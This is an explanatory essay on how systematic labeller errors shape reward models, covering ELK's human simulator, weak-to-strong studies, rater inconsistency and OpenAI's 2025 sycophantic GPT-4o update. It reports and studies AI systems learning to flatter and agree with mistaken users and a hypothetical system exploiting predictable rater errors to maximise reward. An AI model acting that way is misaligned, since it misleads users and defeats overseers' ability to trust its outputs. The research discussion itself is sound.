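The earlier examples mostly assumed that labellers could tell which answer was better. When they can't, the damage to a reward model depends on both the number and the pattern of their mistakes. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, cancel out over many labels. Systematic label errors follow a predictable pattern, so a model can learn them like any other rule.

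### Errors that cancel and errors that a model learns

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but labellers press the wrong button in a random 20% of comparisons. A still wins 80% of the labels, so a reward model still scores it higher. If only a fraction p of people prefer A, then A's share of the labels is

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p

which is above one half whenever p is. The order of the two answers survives, but the gap between their scores shrinks. With p = 0.9, it falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

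Random errors also make labels less informative. When everyone agrees and 20% of labels are flipped, each label provides 0.28 bits instead of 1, so a developer needs about 3.6 times as many. This matters most for rare exceptions. The 50 prompts about dangerous medicines produced only about five useful labels, and at this error rate the majority of five labels is wrong 5.8% of the time.

Now suppose labellers never press the wrong button, but in 20% of pairs they can't check the facts. In those pairs they always choose the answer that agrees with the user, which is the better answer half the time.

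| Type of error | Wrong labels | Labels that the intended preference predicts | Labels that the best possible rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips in 20% of pairs | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement decides 20% of pairs | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The second collection has half as many wrong labels, but it is more dangerous to train on. Random flips are unpredictable, so no rule fits the first collection better than the intended preference. The rule "choose the better answer, but choose agreement when the facts are hard to check" fits every label in the second. Collecting more labels from the same people strengthens the evidence for that rule. Testing on held-back labels would not reveal the mistake either, because a model that had learned it would score 100%, while one that had learned the intended preference would score 90%.

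### Predicting the labeller

Yudkowsky makes a general argument from such errors in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal that MIRI published in 2022. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts the errors and gives high scores to cases that cause people to err. A powerful system that maximised those scores would look for such cases.

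Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the two things a model might learn. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. To predict the picture correctly, the system has to represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

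One possible reporter, the direct translator, turns the system's own picture of events into words people understand. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person is right. When people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

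If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, but if they make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

The same distinction applies to a reward model. Suppose a policy confidently states that two medicines are safe together, and labellers who don't know about the interaction prefer this to a correct warning. A pretrained network may represent the interaction because its training data described it. A reward model that worked like the direct translator would use that information and score the warning higher. One that worked like the human simulator would use information about what labellers tend to believe, and would correctly predict their choice.

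Yudkowsky's argument is about a model that fits human judgements perfectly, but real reward models fit them far less well. They may fail to learn some of the labellers' errors for the same reasons they fail to learn some of the labellers' preferences. The practical question is whether they learn the preferences or the errors first.

### The hope that simplicity removes the errors

If the intended preference is simpler than the labellers' mistakes, simplicity bias would lead the network to learn the preference and treat the mistakes as noise. Harris and colleagues suggest that the preference may be simpler for a pretrained model.

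Kasetty and colleagues' compression argument gives a rough idea of when this would work, and the figures are the same as for genuine exceptions. If describing the labellers' habit of choosing agreement takes 1,000 extra bits, learning the habit saves more bits than it adds after about 2,100 labels in the agreement example. If the habit causes a wrong label in only one pair in 1,000, it takes about 88,000 labels.

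A strong enough preference for the simple rule can keep a model from learning rare labelling errors, as long as the dataset isn't too large. But if an error in one pair in 1,000 is too rare to justify a longer rule, so is a needed exception that is equally rare and equally hard to describe. The labels alone don't distinguish the two, so the model can learn the exception without the error only if the exception is shorter to describe. This could happen if, for example, pretraining has given the network a strong feature for dangerous drug interactions but not for labellers' ignorance of them.

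Some common labeling errors are probably easier to learn than the intended preference. Harris and colleagues give the example of "prefer the answer that agrees with the user", a very simple but unwanted rule that models tend to learn because it explains many labels. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models often sided with mistaken users, which fits this explanation.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether a penalty on complexity would at least favour the direct translator when the labels are perfect. None of the simple penalties they examined did so in every case they could imagine. The translator seems simpler than the human simulator because it only has to connect each human concept to the system's own model of the world, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world. But that connection may become more complicated as the system becomes more capable.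 If the system represented the world as atoms, the translator would need a long definition of "person" or "diamond", while the simulator would be no more complicated than before. These are worst-case arguments about an idealised system, so they show how training could go wrong but not how often it would.

Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about wrong labels than about the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. If a training method favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so if there were few enough errors. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Preference datasets have far higher error rates, but random errors don't count towards this limit, because the human simulator can't predict them either.

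### Strong models trained on weak labels

Researchers can test the hope directly by letting a weak model stand in for the fallible labeller. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They then measured how much of the difference the larger model had made up:

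gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the small model, the student is the large model trained on its weak labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. The student would recover 0% of the gap between teacher and ceiling if it copied all of the teacher's mistakes, and 100% if it copied none.

On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, so strong models can correct some of their teachers' errors even when they train only on those teachers' labels. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. If the teacher were right on 60% of comparisons and the ceiling were 70%, such a student would reach 61%.

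In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer reward models and checked whether the students' improvements carried over to other data. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a teacher with one to two billion parameters on half of the training labels, then used it to relabel the other half for a student with eight billion. They tested every student on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

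The table shows how far the students fell short of an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels of the collection used for testing. The last column shows how much of the shortfall on other collections came from using the teacher's labels instead of the original ones.

| Training method | Shortfall, same collection | Shortfall, other collections | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
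| Ordinary training on the weak labels | 1.01 points | 6.37 points | 1.15 points |
| With a bonus for confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| With a penalty for changing the pretrained representations | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Averaged over the 12 combinations of model family and collection, the teachers started only about 2.2 points below the ceiling, so the students could come close to it without improving much. With ordinary training, the students made up about 1.2 of those points, which left them about a point below the ceiling on their own collections. The small starting gap makes this result look much better than the one from 2023. In three of the 12 combinations, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

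Accuracy fell more when the models were tested on another collection, and the teachers' mistakes did not cause most of that loss. For example, a Llama model trained on the original labels of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, was right on 79.3% of new HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61.0% of the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. The same model trained on HH-RLHF's own helpfulness labels reached 72.6%. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF, and the labellers followed different instructions. Some of the loss may therefore reflect real differences in what the labellers wanted.

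Le and colleagues propose the penalty in the last row of the table. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model processes the same answers as the student, and a small penalty is added to the student's loss for representing them differently. This removed most of the damage from weak labels, which is some evidence that the student gets the better rule from pretraining and gradually loses it by fitting faulty labels. The penalty did not help in every case, and a Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on HH-RLHF.

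Neither study tests the errors that Yudkowsky describes. The "correct" labels in the reward modelling experiments are the original labels in each dataset, which came from people or, in UltraFeedback, from GPT-4. If those labellers favoured agreement, a student that reached the ceiling would have learned to favour it too. A small model's mistakes may also be harder to copy than a person's. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easy for future models to imitate, since those models learn from so much human writing.

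### Telling the model how reliable a label is

A developer could help a model tell an evaluator's mistakes from their preferences by adding information about the evaluator to its input. Harris and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any it was trained with and test whether its behaviour improves to match.

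In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter language model was trained to judge whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. The training rewards depended on a number s, which described how much the evaluator liked agreement.

| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
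| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If it was spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong sum earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without access to s had nothing to gain from correcting the user. A model with access to s would do best by correcting the user when s was below 1 and agreeing when it was above 1, for an average of 1.125. Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a description that set s to 0, a value never used in training.

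False agreement fell from 47.9% with ordinary training to 21.6% with the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not help. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs with very different outcomes. In six, the model learned to use the description, but in the other three it kept most of the original model's tendency to agree. If the runs within each group were similar, the reported average and spread would put the six at around 10% and the three above 40%.

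In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a different language model on political articles, each written from one of four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Every prompt named the viewpoint. In testing, the researchers asked for an "unbiased" article, and a language model judged whether the answers to opposing requests were even-handed. The share that passed was 49.8% without the descriptions and 64.8% with them. The original model, which was not trained on the biased articles, scored 82.0%, though it also refused requests more often. The descriptions therefore undid part of the damage from the biased data, but leaving the data out would have been better.

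In the experiment with political articles, the examples leaned in both directions, so an unbiased article lay somewhere between them. In the addition experiment, all the evaluators liked agreement to some degree, so the model had to extend the pattern beyond anything it had seen. Labellers who share a blind spot pose the same kind of problem as the addition experiment, where a third of the runs failed.

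Harris and colleagues trained language models on small artificial tasks and did not test reward models. A reward model could similarly take as input whether a labeller had checked the facts, and developers could then use it to predict the judgement of someone who had. But the researchers knew exactly how biased each evaluator was because they had chosen the bias, whereas with human labels someone would have to find that out.

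### Labellers who contradict themselves

One way to measure reliability is to ask people the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for places where this had happened by accident. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, scores for similar requests differed by that much in 36% of cases.

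Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person saw the message "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to explain such answers. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. They also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, one user gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West was a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the user was thinking about.

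The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They based this choice on the content of the exchange and didn't ask the raters what they had been thinking, so the proportions are less informative than they look.

A reward model could average out random contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that these weren't random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

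The shape of the scale could explain part of this link. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then give more influence to strict people, who may or may not be better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Ratings may also vary more than comparisons, since someone who can't decide whether a reply deserves 54 or 87 might still reliably choose it over a worse one.

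Repeating questions can reveal inconsistent answers, but not mistakes that a labeller makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while the developer means something broader. That person would pass every consistency test, as would the labellers in the agreement example, who chose the agreeable answer whenever they couldn't check the facts.

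### The GPT-4o update

A stable bias in feedback can get through testing, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

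Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good but did not measure sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

The user trial could not independently check for this error. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, they will reward it both when they rate responses for training and when they try out the finished model. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed a problem. OpenAI has since said that it will consider blocking a release over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

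This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It says only that they likely amplified the shift. The episode is therefore good evidence that feedback from millions of users can contain a bias that more feedback of the same kind won't correct, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from that feedback.

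### What assisted labellers can add

Labellers can make fewer systematic errors if something points out what they have missed. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to raise possible objections to a labeller's judgement. In the medicines example, the critic would mention the interaction, and the labeller could look it up. A labeller who still couldn't settle the question might decline to judge, which does less harm than giving a confident wrong label. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising a model only when its answer is clearly worse than an alternative, so that training puts less pressure on it to copy arbitrary human choices.

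In the agreement example, a critic that prevented nine out of ten mistakes would reduce the share of wrong labels from 10% to 1%. On the same assumptions as before, the labellers' habit would then become worth learning after about 12,400 labels instead of 2,100. More labels could therefore be used to teach the intended preference, but a big enough collection would still make the habit worth learning.

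If developers train the critic on people's opinions of which objections are convincing, it can learn to be persuasive rather than accurate. It may also miss the same problems as the reward model if both start from the same pretrained network. And it can only help when there is a fact to find out, such as that two medicines are dangerous together. No fact would settle whether "Hi there! How can I help you today?" deserves 10 points or 100, so letting labellers answer "no preference" in such cases would keep a made-up opinion out of the training data.
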